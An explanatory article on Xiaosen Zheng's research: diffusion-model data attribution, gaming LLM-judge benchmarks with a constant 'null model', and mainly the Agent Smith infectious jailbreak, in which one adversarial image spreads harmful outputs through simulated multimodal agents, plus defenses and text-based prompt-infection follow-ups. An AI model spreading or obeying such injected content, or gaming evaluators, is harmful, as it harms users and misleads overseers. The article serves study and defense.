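# Xiaosen Zheng's research on infectious jailbreaks and few-shot jailbreaking

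## Who is Xiaosen Zheng, and what has he studied besides jailbreaks?

Xiaosen Zheng is a computer scientist who studies the safety of AI models and the data used to train them. Two of his papers, both from 2024, are about getting models to do what their developers trained them to refuse. In *Agent Smith*, Gu, Zheng and colleagues (2024) simulated up to a million AI agents and found that one altered image could spread harmful behaviour through nearly all of them. The other paper, with Zheng as first author, appeared at the machine learning conference NeurIPS and is about few-shot jailbreaking, in which an attacker puts a few sample exchanges into a prompt to get past a model's refusals.

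Zheng earned a bachelor's degree in software engineering at Central South University in 2019 and went on to doctoral research at Singapore Management University (SMU) under Jing Jiang, who works on natural language processing. Jiang is now at the Australian National University, according to Salazar's profile, *Professor Jing Jang* [sic]. As a doctoral student, Zheng interned at Sea AI Lab in Singapore, where he worked with Tianyu Pang, Chao Du, Qian Liu and Min Lin. At least one of them has co-authored nearly everything he has published since. Zheng lists his subjects as data-centric AI and AI safety on his homepage, and as interpretability and safety on his GitHub profile. The homepage also describes him as a fifth-year doctoral student, but its only date is a 2024 copyright line, so he may have finished by now. In October 2025, *Nonparametric Data Attribution for Diffusion Models* (Zhao,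 Du and colleagues, 2025) still listed him, as third author, at both SMU and Sea AI Lab.

*Agent Smith* has three joint first authors, Xiangming Gu, Zheng and Pang, who contributed equally. The lab's summary of the project doesn't separate their work. Zheng's views on AI safety are also hard to tell apart from his co-authors' views, because they appear in jointly written papers.

Suppose a family has an app that reads photos of the fridge and orders groceries. The model inside it is multimodal because it takes images as well as text. The app as a whole is an agent, meaning a model with a memory, and often with tools such as a shopping account, that acts over many steps. The model is also aligned, meaning its developers trained it to be helpful and to refuse harmful requests, such as helping someone make a weapon. A jailbreak is an input that gets the model to answer a request it would otherwise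 refuse. An attacker can hide one in an adversarial image, such as a fridge photo with pixel changes that are too slight for the family to notice but make the model misbehave.

### Tracing a generated image to its training data

Zheng's earliest listed paper, *An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP* (Zheng and Jiang, 2022), is about how language-processing models memorize their training examples. In his next paper, *Intriguing Properties of Data Attribution on Diffusion Models*, Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2023) studied data attribution for image generators, the problem of identifying which training pictures most influenced a generated picture. They presented the paper at the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) in 2024.

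The generators were diffusion models, the family that Stable Diffusion belongs to. To train one, developers take a picture and mix random noise into it at one of, say, 1,000 strengths. The noisy picture at strength t is

xₜ = √ᾱₜ · x + √(1 − ᾱₜ) · ε,

where x is the clean picture, ε is the noise, and ᾱₜ falls from 1 towards 0 as t grows. A neural network takes in the noisy picture and outputs a guess at the noise, written ε̂ here. The training loss is the average squared difference between ε̂ and ε, and training adjusts the network's parameters to shrink it. To generate a new picture, one starts with pure noise and uses the network to remove it a little at a time.

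Tracing a generated image back to the training set has practical uses. Diffusion models sometimes reproduce training images, and in *The Journey, Not the Destination* (2023) Georgiev and colleagues proposed using attribution to help detect privacy leaks and trace the source of content when copyright is at issue. Zheng and colleagues had in mind artists who want credit or payment when a model has learned from their work.

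The direct way to measure a training picture's influence is to leave it out, train the model again and see what changes. Doing this well for a whole training set can take thousands or tens of thousands of training runs. Gradients offer a cheaper estimate. In 2023 Park and colleagues published a gradient method called TRAK, short for "tracing with the randomly-projected after kernel", which they designed for classifiers. On a diffusion model it goes roughly like this:

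1. Take the trained network and one training picture, and compute the gradient of the loss on that picture. The gradient is a list with one number per parameter, and each number gives the rate at which the loss would change if that parameter moved. For the network that Zheng and colleagues trained on small photos, the list has 35.7 million entries.
2. Multiply the list by a random matrix to compress it, in their main experiments to 32,768 entries. Random compression of this kind roughly preserves how similar two lists are.
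3. Do the same for every training picture and stack the results into a matrix Φ. Do it for the generated picture as well, which gives a single compressed list φ.
4. Compute φᵀ(ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹Φᵀ, which contains one score per training picture.

If two pictures pull the parameters in the same direction, training on one should have changed the loss on the other, and step 4 measures that overlap. The middle factor discounts directions that most training pictures share, so a picture scores high when it shares something distinctive with the output. The full version of TRAK also weights each training picture and averages over several models trained on different subsets. Zheng and colleagues mostly used a single model, and the weights all become 1 when the loss is also the quantity to be explained. Because the loss is an average over 1,000 noise strengths, they had to compute gradients at several of them,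 usually 10 or 100 spaced evenly.

A score like this is an estimate, and researchers check it by doing some of the retraining. Zhao and colleagues, who reused the setup, drew 64 random subsets, each with half of the training pictures, and trained three models on every subset with different random seeds. For a given test picture, the average loss of the three models is the true outcome for that subset. The attribution method's prediction is the sum of its scores for the pictures in the subset. The linear datamodeling score (LDS) is the rank correlation between the 64 predictions and the 64 outcomes. A method that ranks all the subsets correctly gets 100%, and one whose scores are unrelated to the outcomes gets about 0.

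Zheng and colleagues first used TRAK as the theory prescribes, with the gradient of the training loss. They say it was by luck that they tried other functions and got higher scores. Their final version, diffusion-TRAK or D-TRAK, keeps the formula in step 4 but takes the gradient of the squared size of ε̂, the network's guess, and ignores the true noise. On CIFAR-2, a set of 5,000 small photos from two classes, with gradients at all 1,000 noise strengths, this change raised the LDS on held-out pictures from 22.42% to 32.37%. The improvement is surprising because the test measures how the loss changes from subset to subset, so the gradient of the loss ought to be the most informative, and nobody trains a diffusion model to make its noise guesses large or small. The average of the guess and two other measures of its size also beat the loss, though its largest single entry did not. Weighting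 the loss as probability theory recommends lowered the score to 13.19%.

They then looked for the point where the improvement begins. The gradient of the loss is 2(ε̂ − ε) · ∇ε̂ and that of the D-TRAK function is 2ε̂ · ∇ε̂, where ∇ε̂ is the gradient of the network's guess. The two differ only in what multiplies ∇ε̂, so the authors varied that multiplier using the form ηε̂ − (1 − η)ε, with TRAK at η = 0.5 and D-TRAK at η = 1. Scores were lowest at TRAK and rose in both directions away from it. Even at η = 0, where the multiplier is only the random noise, the method did better than with the real loss. The authors interpret this as a sign that the alternatives preserve more of the information in ∇ε̂. That seems plausible, since ε̂ − ε is the network's remaining error, which training has made small, but it describes the pattern more than it explains it.

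The result also held on larger and more varied data than CIFAR-2: the full CIFAR-10 photo set, the CelebA set of faces, and two selections from ArtBench, a collection of paintings. They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on the ArtBench selections. The table shows the LDS, in percent, on newly generated pictures.

| Training set | TRAK, 10 noise strengths | TRAK, 100 | D-TRAK, 10 | D-TRAK, 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
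| CIFAR-2 | 5.78 | 15.87 | 18.82 | 25.67 |
| CIFAR-10 | 2.20 | 10.33 | 11.05 | 16.11 |
| ArtBench-2 | 7.78 | 20.02 | 24.16 | 26.53 |
| ArtBench-5 | 8.79 | 19.54 | 21.56 | 23.85 |

On CelebA with 10 noise strengths, TRAK scored 7.02 and D-TRAK scored 16.84. In every row of the results table, D-TRAK with 10 strengths beat TRAK with 100, using about a tenth of the gradient computation. Looking for similar pictures did poorly, scoring 4.01 on CIFAR-2 with CLIP, a model that turns images into lists of numbers.

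Some of D-TRAK's lead depends on the test conditions. It works best on the fully trained network, while TRAK does better on some earlier snapshot of the training run. On ArtBench-2, TRAK roughly matched D-TRAK when it used its best snapshot and all 1,000 noise strengths. Zheng and his coauthors reply that searching for that snapshot would take too much computation in practice, which is fair, though it means D-TRAK's lead is partly about computation. The best score in the table is 26.53 out of a possible 100, which might be enough for picking out training pictures to inspect but looks like a weak basis for dividing up royalties.

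A second test was more direct. For 60 generated pictures on each of three training sets, the authors removed the 1,000 training pictures with the highest scores, trained the model again and generated each picture from the same random seed. If the method has found the right pictures, the new version should look different. On CIFAR-2 the median distance between old and new was 8.97 with D-TRAK's choices and 5.90 with TRAK's; on CelebA it was 15.07 against 11.02. D-TRAK won on ArtBench-2 too. (On CIFAR-2, 1,000 pictures is a fifth of the training set, so this says little about the influence of any single one.)

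Zheng and colleagues did not claim to know why this works. They concluded that, at least for models this complicated, a method derived from theory under simplifying assumptions may do worse than one with no theoretical justification. They also found similar results in other work. Park and colleagues had noticed that the gradient of the loss was a poor choice in classification, and researchers who build adversarial images have long had better results with gradients of other functions than with the gradient of the model's own loss.

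Researchers have since responded in two different ways. Jinxu Lin and colleagues went back to theory in *Diffusion Attribution Score* (2024), which appeared at ICLR in 2025. They analysed why TRAK fits diffusion models badly, derived a new score from the way these models generate pictures, and reported higher LDS results than existing methods on CIFAR, CelebA and ArtBench. If their results hold up, the problem was with one particular theory, borrowed from classifiers, and the 2023 result is weaker evidence against using theory in general than it first seemed.

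Zhao and colleagues, including Zheng, developed a method that scores training pictures against a generated picture without gradients or access to the network. It starts from the exact formula for a perfect noise-remover on a finite training set, which weights each training picture by how likely it is that the noisy picture came from it. A network that followed this formula exactly could only reproduce its training set, so the method applies the same weighting to small patches. The closer a patch of a training picture is to a patch of the generated one, the more weight it gets. A training picture's score is the sum over its 100 best-matching patches for each spot in the generated picture, averaged over five noise strengths. On generated pictures, the method scored 15.91 on CIFAR-2, 7.41 on CIFAR-10 and 13.92 on CelebA, well above TRAK and somewhat below D-TRAK, which scored 18.82, 11.05 and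 16.84.

Those D-TRAK figures are for 10 noise strengths, though. With 100, D-TRAK had already reached 25.67 on CIFAR-2, so the gap is wider than the comparison shows. In the removal test on CIFAR-2, the patch method scored slightly higher than D-TRAK, 8.43 to 7.68, but that is again below the 8.97 D-TRAK scored in the earlier paper.

The patch method gives the same answer for every model trained on the same pictures. The authors admit this sounds paradoxical for a method meant to explain a model's output, and call it a principled guess about how the data might have shaped the generated picture. The guess does well, which suggests that much of what attribution methods pick up lies in the training pictures themselves, whatever network someone trains on them. The method could help an artist who has no access to a company's model, but the artist would still need the training set, which companies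 often keep private too.

*Attributing HOW, Not Just WHICH* (October 2026) continues this line of work. It cites the D-TRAK paper alongside newer methods that attribute single regions of a picture or single concepts.

### Data mixtures and AI judges

Zheng also worked on training data in *RegMix*, an ICLR 2025 paper to which he and Qian Liu contributed equally. *RegMix* treats the choice of a data mixture for pre-training language models as a regression problem.

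*Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (2024), a paper at the same conference, examined whether the tests used to rank language models can be gamed. Many developers use automatic benchmarks, in which another language model judges the answers, because human graders are slow and expensive. Zheng, Pang and colleagues entered a "null model", a program that returns the same text whatever the question. It got a win rate of 86.5% on AlpacaEval 2.0, even after the benchmark's correction for the advantage that long answers have with AI judges, and scored 83.0 on Arena-Hard-Auto and 9.55 out of 10 on MT-Bench. All three were top-ranked results. A high score from an AI judge is therefore weak evidence of ability when the entrant had a reason to game the judge, and companies have such a reason because a good ranking brings a lot of publicity to a new model. The researchers called their experiments a proof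 of concept and asked benchmark designers to build in defenses against cheating. They expected that a real cheat could use a language model to write answers that are much harder to spot.

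## How did one image jailbreak a simulated population of agents?

To jailbreak a thousand agents with an ordinary jailbreak, an attacker has to reach each one. Gu and colleagues asked whether an attacker could compromise just one agent and have the jailbreak spread through conversations between agents, without further help. They called this an infectious jailbreak and tested it in a simulation where agents chat in pairs about pictures.

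### One round of chat

Each agent has a multimodal model, a memory of its last three exchanges, an album of ten pictures and a retrieval module that picks pictures from the album. When the memory or the album is full, the oldest item drops out. The agents all run the same model, so the researchers gave each one its own character, such as a snooty frog whose hobby was nature, and a random set of pictures, mostly from data on the video game *Animal Crossing*.

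A round goes like this:

1. The simulation splits the agents at random into questioners and answerers, and pairs each questioner with one answerer.
2. The questioner writes a short plan for which picture to talk about, based on its character and its memory.
3. The retrieval module uses CLIP, which can turn text as well as images into lists of numbers, to find the picture in the questioner's album that best matches the plan.
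4. The questioner asks something about that picture and sends the picture and the question to its partner, which answers.
5. Both agents store the question and answer in memory. The picture also goes into the answerer's album.

In one harmless sample chat, a mouse picked a picture of a cushion and asked about its material and size, and a deer replied that it was probably cotton or polyester. The deer then had the cushion picture too and could bring it up with another agent in a later round. (On the lab's project page, Gu and colleagues put the picture in the questioner's album instead. That must be a slip, because the questioner already has it and nothing would spread.)

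An adversarial image must meet three conditions to produce an infectious jailbreak. The retrieval module must pick it over every other picture in the album, whatever the plan is. The image must make the questioner ask a harmful question that the attacker chose in advance. And the answerer, given the image and that question, must reply with a harmful answer. Retrieval alone is enough for the image to spread, while the harm comes from the question and answer. An agent with the image in its album is a carrier, whether or not it is misbehaving. A carrier can infect its partner only when it is the questioner, a restriction added to make the attack harder.

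To make such an image, the attacker needs access to the internals of both the multimodal model and CLIP, and then needs a way to put the image into one agent's album. *Cowpox* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a paper about a defense, describes an attacker who fully controls this "Patient Zero" and has no access to any other agent. Someone could do this by adding their own agent to an open network of agents. *Catching the Infection Before It Spreads* (Ma, Yang and Zhang, 2026) makes the same assumption and calls it "readily achievable in practical deployments". That seems right for agents built on an open model, since anyone can download its weights, but much less so for those built on a model whose weights a company keeps private.

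### Results with 256 agents

Most of the experiments used 256 agents running LLaVA-1.5 7B, an open model with about seven billion parameters, and started with a single carrier. The harmful targets came from AdvBench, a standard collection of harmful texts. Gu and colleagues first gave the model all 574 AdvBench strings without any attack and checked the responses by hand. They excluded the 28 that made it misbehave, drew five targets at random from the rest, and averaged the results.

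For simplicity, the researchers used the same sentence, such as an insult or a call to violence, as both the harmful question and the harmful answer. They counted a jailbreak as successful only if an agent repeated that sentence exactly. This is good evidence that an attacker can dictate what the agents output, but weaker evidence that the agents would help somebody with a dangerous task that takes many steps.

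The current infection ratio is the share of agents that give the target output in the current round, and the cumulative ratio is the share that have given it at least once so far. The researchers measured infection in two styles of chat. In one, the agents exchanged short, fairly uniform remarks, such as a question about which plant was in a hanging planter. In the other, instructions to stay in character made the chats longer and more varied, so the image had to work after many different conversations. The table gives the current infection ratio, in percent, for an image altered only in a six-pixel-wide border.

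| Style of chat | Round 8 | Round 16 | Round 24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short and uniform | 14.1 | 90.6 | 99.1 |
| Varied | 9.5 | 81.5 | 98.1 |

The slow start comes from the chat rules. A carrier asks the questions in only half of its rounds, so while most agents are still clean, the number of carriers grows by about half per round at best. After eight rounds the image had spread from one agent to a few dozen, and eight rounds later it had reached most of the population. Varied chats delayed the spread by about one to three rounds. Zheng and coauthors also tried a wider frame and two levels of slight change across the whole picture. With varied chats, these produced infection rates of 82% to 87% at round 16 and 98% to 99% at round 24. These tests used new characters and albums, so the image also worked on agents it had not been fitted to.

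Gu and colleagues also tested two simpler attacks, a picture with harmful instructions written on it and a text with the same purpose placed in one agent's chat memory. Neither got any agent to produce the target output. The test used only one template for each attack, so it doesn't rule out infection through text, and Ma and colleagues cite other work in which malicious prompts spread between agents.

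The remaining comparison was with an attacker who uses an ordinary adversarial image to jailbreak one new agent per round. Even if every attempt succeeds, the attacker reaches 32 of the 256 agents after 32 rounds. The growth is linear, so a million agents would take a million rounds. Gu and colleagues point out in their conference slides that agents would meanwhile be losing the image from their albums.

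The infection also worked on the larger LLaVA-1.5 13B and on InstructBLIP 7B, another open model. In a mixed population, with half the agents on LLaVA-1.5 7B and half on InstructBLIP, nearly all the agents in both halves were producing the target output by the end. The researchers had prepared that image using both models, so the test shows that one image can work on two known models at once, but it doesn't show whether the image would work on a model the attacker has never seen.

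They also ran a version in which the target was a function call, a line of structured text that software reads as a command. Nearly all the agents produced it before round 24. The call was to a function named "purge", with humans as its object, but the function was a placeholder that only printed a message, and no agent had real tools. The result still matters for agents that do, because a program that executes whatever function calls its model writes would have executed this one.

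Other researchers have since reproduced the basic result. Ma and colleagues ran the attack as a baseline for their own defense, with 128 LLaVA-1.5 agents and four carriers at the start. Roughly half the agents were infected by round 8 and nearly all by round 16.

### The million-agent run

The best-known result, the one in the paper's title, needs careful interpretation. In the caption to their first figure, Gu and colleagues describe a population of one million agents in which the attacker gives the image to one randomly selected agent, and the infection ratio reaches about 100% after 27 to 31 rounds. In their abstract, they also mention a million agents just before claiming that giving the image to any one randomly chosen agent is enough to spread the jailbreak.

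The main text and an appendix give a different starting point from the one a reader would infer from the abstract and first figure. To save computation, Gu and colleagues put the same image into 1,024 albums before the first round, so one in every 1,024 of the 1,048,576 (2²⁰) agents carried it from the beginning. They ran only one harmful target at this size, and the current infection ratio reached 96.2% at round 22. Simulating 32 rounds with a million agents takes nearly a month on eight A100s, a type of data-center GPU. The researchers disclosed the starting share on the same slide as the result.

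If every carrier that asks a question passes the image on and no agent ever loses it, 1,024 initial copies should infect about 96% of the population by round 22, which is almost exactly what happened in the simulation. A single copy would need about 17 rounds to become a thousand, so it would reach 96% at around round 39. At round 31, the end of the caption's range, it would on average have reached less than a quarter of the agents. The caption's 27 to 31 rounds therefore fit a start with 1,024 carriers rather than one.

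One copy would very probably have been enough, though it would have spread more slowly. A single carrier was enough in the populations of 256 and 1,024 agents, and the larger one took only a little longer. The researchers haven't directly tested how the delay grows in populations bigger than that. Their runs with 2¹⁴ and 2¹⁷ agents started with 16 and 128 copies of the image, and reached 95.0% and 96.0% at round 22. All three large runs therefore started with one carrier per 1,024 agents, and with the same starting share, the size of the population should hardly matter. The claim that a single image needs only a few extra rounds in a much bigger population is based on the step from 256 to 1,024 agents and the researchers' equations for the spread.

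### Images that spread without the exact output

The attack became unreliable with smaller changes to the image. In varied chats, some infections failed if the altered frame was narrower than six pixels, or if changes across the whole picture moved each color value by less than 8 steps on a scale of 255. Gu and colleagues examined three failures with a four-pixel frame. One infection grew very slowly, one climbed and then suddenly collapsed, and one stayed low throughout.

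In all three cases, carriers kept retrieving the image and passing it to their partners at a high rate, but the chance that an agent looking at the image would produce the exact target dropped. The authors suggest that the agents' memories filled up with new exchanges as the chats went on, and the image no longer worked reliably alongside them.

Many of the outputs were near misses. One agent replaced part of an insult with a different insult. Others gave the whole harmful sentence and then added something irrelevant, such as a request to name the color of the sky. Zheng and his coauthors argue that exact matching undercounts the harm. They rescored the outputs from round 31 with BLEU, a measure of word overlap that runs from 0 to 1, and got averages of 0.83, 0.58 and 0.63 for the three cases. An automatic toxicity rating, also from 0 to 1, gave 0.95, 0.63 and 0.58.

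The researchers are clearly right about the outputs they quote, since a call to violence is no less harmful when a remark about the sky follows it, so the infection ratios in the main experiments are, if anything, too low. The averages are less convincing for two of the three failures. A score of around 0.6 could come from a mix of very harmful and fairly harmless outputs, and the revised infection curves count any output with a BLEU score above 0.5 as harmful, which is lenient.

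For anyone monitoring such a system, a drop in harmful output is poor evidence that the infection is over, because the image can still be in nearly every agent's album when few agents are producing that output.

### How the simulation differs from real systems

Gu and colleagues call their chat setup a proof of concept, and several of its features favor the attacker. The models were small open ones from 2023, far weaker than the models companies use now, so the experiments provide little evidence about whether an image could control a current model this precisely. An attacker without access to a model's internals would have to make the image on an open model and hope it also worked on the target. Gu and colleagues cite earlier work in which images made that way misled Google's Bard chatbot, but they didn't try it with an infectious image. They also had each model always choose its most likely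 next word, to make the runs reproducible. Many deployed models choose with some randomness, which might produce more of the near misses described above.

The simulation paired agents at random, so any agent could meet any other, and an infected agent soon met clean ones. Agents in a working system may have fixed roles and only a few partners, so an infection could take much longer to spread beyond the group where it started. In every round, half the agents also had to choose and share a picture, and the other half stored whatever picture they received. An agent that books travel or writes code has less reason to share or store pictures.

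Shared weights also help the attacker, because every agent then has the same internals. Wu et al. and Ma et al. kept the single shared model in their experiments, and both acknowledge that it makes the population more vulnerable. The setup is plausible, since thousands of customers may well run agents on the same company's model, but it means the results apply mainly to populations of near-identical agents.

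In the main experiments, each agent passed the image on unchanged, whereas real apps often resize and compress pictures. Such changes hindered the infection in tests but didn't stop it. As a more realistic attack, "Agent Smith" gives the example of an altered app icon that appears in the screenshots of agents operating phones or computers. The attacker's image would then be a small part of a picture that changes from one screen to the next, which is a harder case than any in the simulations.

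## What decides whether the infection dies out, and which defenses achieve it?

An infection lasts only if carriers pass the image on fast enough to make up for copies dropping out of albums. Gu and colleagues expressed this as an equation and derived a condition from it. Any defense that meets the condition will work. The approach goes back to a 1927 epidemiology paper by Kermack and McKendrick, which *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) also cites in its account of epidemics in agent populations.

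### The equation for the spread

Let c be the share of agents that are carriers. The transmission rate β is the chance that a carrier asking a question passes the image to a clean partner in one chat. The recovery rate γ is the chance that a carrier loses the image in one round.

With N agents there are N/2 chats per round. In any one of them, the chance that the questioner is a carrier and the answerer is clean is c(1 − c), and the image then gets across with chance β. A round therefore adds (N/2) · βc(1 − c) carriers on average, while γcN agents lose the image. Dividing by N gives the change in c per round:

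dc/dt = βc(1 − c)/2 − γc

The factor of one half arises because only questioners transmit the image, and only half the agents ask questions in any round. The factor 1 − c slows the spread later, when most of the agents a carrier meets already have the image.

To see where this leads, take c outside a bracket:

dc/dt = c · [β(1 − c)/2 − γ]

The share of carriers, c, grows when the bracket is positive, which happens when c is below 1 − 2γ/β, and shrinks when c is above that level. If β is greater than 2γ, c settles at 1 − 2γ/β, however many carriers there were at the start. If β is 2γ or less, the bracket is negative for every c above zero, and the infection dies out. The paper's defense principle is therefore to reduce β to 2γ or below.

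A carrier keeps the image for 1/γ rounds on average, asks questions in half of them, and infects a clean partner with chance β each time. So early on, when nearly every partner is clean, one carrier infects β/(2γ) others on average, and the infection grows if that number is above one.

In the paper's example, β is 0.8 and γ is 0.1, so an early carrier infects four others. The share of carriers settles at 1 − 0.2/0.8, or 75%. At that point only a quarter of partners are clean, so each carrier infects one other agent before losing the image. If 95% of carriers misbehave in a given round, the infection ratio is 0.95 × 75% = 71.25%. To end the spread, a defender would have to raise γ to 0.4, lower β to 0.2, or combine smaller changes to both. Gu and colleagues also simulated the process with 16,384 agents, and the results matched the equation.

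Whether the infection dies out doesn't depend on the share of carriers that misbehave. A filter that blocks harmful text but lets images through would therefore reduce the visible harm without slowing the image's spread.

A defense that only just meets the condition is also poor in practice, because the infection dies out slowly. If half the agents are carriers and β is 0.8, the equation gives 245 rounds for carriers to fall to 1% of the population when γ is exactly 0.4, compared with about 29 when γ is 0.5.

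### Why a bigger population buys little time

While most of the population is clean, the number of carriers grows by about the same percentage every round. Going from a thousand carriers to a million therefore takes no longer than going from one to a thousand, so the time needed to infect a population grows with the logarithm of its size. Gu and colleagues calculate that with β = 1 and γ = 0, infecting a billion agents takes only about 14 more rounds than infecting a million.

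That figure comes from the differential equation, in which a new carrier starts infecting others immediately. In the simulation, a new carrier has to wait for the next round, so the number of carriers can grow by at most half per round on average. Applying the equation one round at a time gives about 17 extra rounds, because 1.5¹⁷ is roughly 1,000. This calculation isn't in the paper.

The equation describes averages, but a single first carrier may by chance lose the image before passing it on. With the example's β of 0.8 and γ of 0.1, such chance losses would end roughly one outbreak in six, though an attacker could try again.

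### Smaller albums and altered pictures

The easiest way to raise γ in the simulation is to shrink the albums, since new pictures then push the adversarial one out sooner. When Gu and colleagues cut the albums from ten pictures to two, the current infection ratio at round 16 fell from 78% to 54% for an image with a six-pixel altered border, but it still passed 90% by about round 23. With six pictures the infection spread slightly faster than with ten. They attribute this to fuller albums holding more harmless pictures that the retrieval module might choose instead. Giving agents a longer chat memory, up to 15 exchanges instead of three, made little difference.

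A rough estimate shows why the infection didn't die out even with two-picture albums. On average, an agent asks as often as it answers, and it receives a picture only when it answers. By the time two new pictures push the image out, the agent has asked about two questions and, if β is close to 1, infected about two others. That is still more than one, though far fewer than the ten or so it would infect with a ten-picture album.

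With a ratio of two, the equation predicts that carriers should level off at 50%, well below what happened. This is probably because once most agents are carriers, the pictures that push out an old copy are mostly new copies. Gu and colleagues acknowledge that the rates may change from round to round but treat them as constants for simplicity. For small albums, this makes the equation overestimate how many agents will stay clean.

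They also tested whether ordinary image processing, such as random flipping, resizing and compression, would stop the attack. They used an image prepared to withstand these changes, with larger alterations than in most of their experiments. The infection still spread, though the current ratio began to fluctuate noticeably at around 90%. They suggested trying stronger defenses, such as cleaning images with a diffusion model or training the agents' model on adversarial images, but expected attackers to adapt to those too. They left the design of a practical defense as an open question.

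### Cowpox: a cure that spreads like the attack

Wu and colleagues published the first defense aimed at this attack, at the same conference a year later. They assumed that a defender controls only a few agents, which is realistic if the rest run on other people's phones or cars. On these agents, a language model inspects the replies, and when it flags one as harmful, the agent makes a "cure", a picture that the retrieval module ranks above the adversarial image but that leads to normal conversation. The cure then spreads from album to album as the attack does.

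The researchers put Cowpox on four of 128 agents. Without it, 94% to 99% of agents were misbehaving at round 50; with it, 0% to 3% were. That is a real recovery, but it comes late. At the peak, 55% to 78% of agents were misbehaving at once, and by round 32 between 84% and 92% had done so at least once. Putting Cowpox on 16 agents brought the peak down to about 40%. (The undefended baseline contains an error. For two of the attacks, the current infection ratio at round 16 is 61% and the cumulative ratio is 44%, which is impossible. The results at round 50 don't depend on those figures.)

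Recovery comes late because the defense leaves β and γ unchanged until the image reaches a defended agent, so the infection grows unchecked until then. After that, the cure has to convert carriers at a higher rate than the adversarial image converts cured agents back. Wu and colleagues prove that the infection then falls to zero, assuming unlimited chat memory and no recovery without the cure. The inspector judged only 85% to 89% of test outputs correctly, but it doesn't have to be very accurate because a defended agent usually sees the image several times.

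Wu and colleagues tested an adaptive attack, meaning one adjusted to the defense it faces. At round 65, the attacker modified the cure into a new adversarial image that the retrieval module was more likely to select, and released it. The second wave of infections peaked much lower than the first. Wu and colleagues argue that the defender has the easier task, since a cure only has to be retrieved, while the attacker's image has to be retrieved and also produce the harmful output. That seems right, but the attacker still moves first each time, and every new image can infect agents until a defended agent encounters it and makes another cure.

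Cowpox can also make the whole population's conversations monotonous, because the defended agents tend to pick the same one or two cures.

### Cleaning each agent before it chats

Ma and colleagues designed their defense, Foresight-Guided Local Purification (FLP), to avoid that side effect. It runs on every agent and doesn't spread anything. Before chatting with others, an agent privately acts out conversations between invented characters, four by default. In a clean agent, the characters choose different pictures and talk about different things, while in an infected one they keep choosing the same picture and producing similar text. If the variety of both pictures and text falls below the normal range, FLP treats the agent as infected. When the agent's behavior has just changed sharply, FLP deletes the newest picture and chat record. Otherwise it repeatedly splits the album in half and tests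 each part until it has narrowed the problem to three pictures or fewer, then deletes those.

Over 64 rounds, at most 5.47% of the 128 agents ever misbehaved, and none did under five of the eight versions of the attack. In the paper's own runs of Cowpox, 94.5% to 100% of agents misbehaved at least once in most settings. The table shows the highest current infection ratio, in percent, for one version of the attack on three models.

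| Model | No defense | Cowpox | FLP |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | 100 | 40.6 | 0 |
| InternVL2 8B | 92.2 | 74.2 | 0 |
| Qwen2-VL 7B | 90.6 | 82.8 | 0 |

Ma and colleagues also list results for InstructBLIP, but these are identical to the InternVL2 results, so one set is probably a copying mistake.

FLP clearly meets the β condition. Since β can't be more than 1, any defense that clears at least half of all carriers in every round will end the spread, however infectious the image is. In separate tests, FLP flagged 88% to 100% of infected agents, and its cleaning step removed 97.7% of the adversarial images. If it maintains those rates in every round, γ is above 0.8.

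FLP has moderate drawbacks. It makes the agents take about twice as long to run, wrongly flags 6% to 7% of clean agents, and deleted about a fifth of the harmless pictures in the cleaning test. It also has to run on every agent, or at least on enough of them to keep the average γ high, whereas Cowpox needs to run on only a few.

The more serious gap is that Ma and colleagues didn't run an adaptive attack. They argue that one would be hard to build, because an infectious image has to produce repetitive behavior, which FLP detects. But an image doesn't have to be retrieved every time to spread. If carriers that escape detection lose the image at a rate of 0.1, any β above 0.2 is enough for it to keep spreading. An agent that brings up the image in only some of its chats might look varied enough to pass, though it would take an experiment to find out.

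### Defenses for agents that exchange text

Most agents in use exchange text more than pictures, and much of the later defense work deals with text exchange. In *INFA-Guard*, Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2026) distinguish the agents an attacker controls from the ones those agents have misled. They found that when a defense dealt with only the first group, attacks succeeded more often by the third round of discussion than when it covered both, by 11% for attacks through memory and 30% for attacks through tools. We would expect this from the spread model, because removing the first carrier changes neither β nor γ for the rest.

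Their defense uses a neural network that analyzes what each agent writes and which agents it talks to. The defense replaces suspected attackers with copies of clean agents and uses a language model to correct the replies of misled agents. With agents running GPT-4o mini, this cut the attack success rate after three rounds from 38.3% to 6.1% for memory attacks and from 67.5% to 2.1% for tool attacks. It was less effective against misleading arguments on common-sense questions, where the rate fell from 59.3% to 23.3%. Zhou and colleagues used existing types of attack and reported success rates rather than β and γ, so the results don't show whether an infection would die out in a large population.

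A simpler defense is to vaccinate agents by giving them false memories. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes a test by Peigné and colleagues in which seven agents ran a simulated chemical laboratory and a malicious prompt could lead to an explosion. Without a defense, the system avoided the explosion in 76.7% of cases. A planted memory of having refused such a prompt raised this to 83.3%, and a memory of also having warned the other agents raised it to 90.0%. The agents remained about as willing as before to accept unusual but harmless requests. The improvement is useful but modest, and seven agents are too few to show much about epidemics.

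Other proposals focus on the messages agents exchange. Lee and Tiwari's *Prompt Infection* (2024), which showed that malicious instructions can pass between text-based agents, suggests labeling everything an agent writes so that other agents don't mistake it for a user's request. *PropGuard* (2026) has a language model check a suspect agent's memory, incoming messages and tool outputs to trace the source of the corruption. A survey, *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety* (2026), recommends that agents treat each other's messages as limited contributions instead of trusted instructions.

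Limiting contacts may matter as much as hardening the agents. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers* (2026) models how an attack spreads among AI trading agents and finds that the spread depends on the chance of success per contact multiplied by the number of contacts. Making agents ten times harder to infect therefore doesn't help if each one also has ten times as many contacts. On a forum where every agent reads every post, even the most resistant model compared passes the threshold for spread once there are more than ten agents. Infection is slower in *Agent Smith*, where each agent chats with one partner per round.

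### Influence on later research

Several groups have since built text-based versions of the attack, and some of them deal with limits of the original simulation:

- *Infecting LLM Agents via Generalizable Adversarial Attack* found text that agents would repeat to each other across many contexts, even when a defense rewrote the prompts.
- Men, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *A Troublemaker with Contagious Jailbreak Makes Chaos in Honest Towns*, studied agents with separate memories, arranged in lines and stars as well as in groups of 100.
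- *AgentWorm* (2026) projects that infection would settle near 95% even with the most cautious model tested, if operators cleaned only 5% of infected agents per cycle.
- *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) describes an attack that spread through files shared between otherwise separate assistants and reached 60% to 80% of agents in larger simulations, even with the recent model GPT-5.6 Luna.

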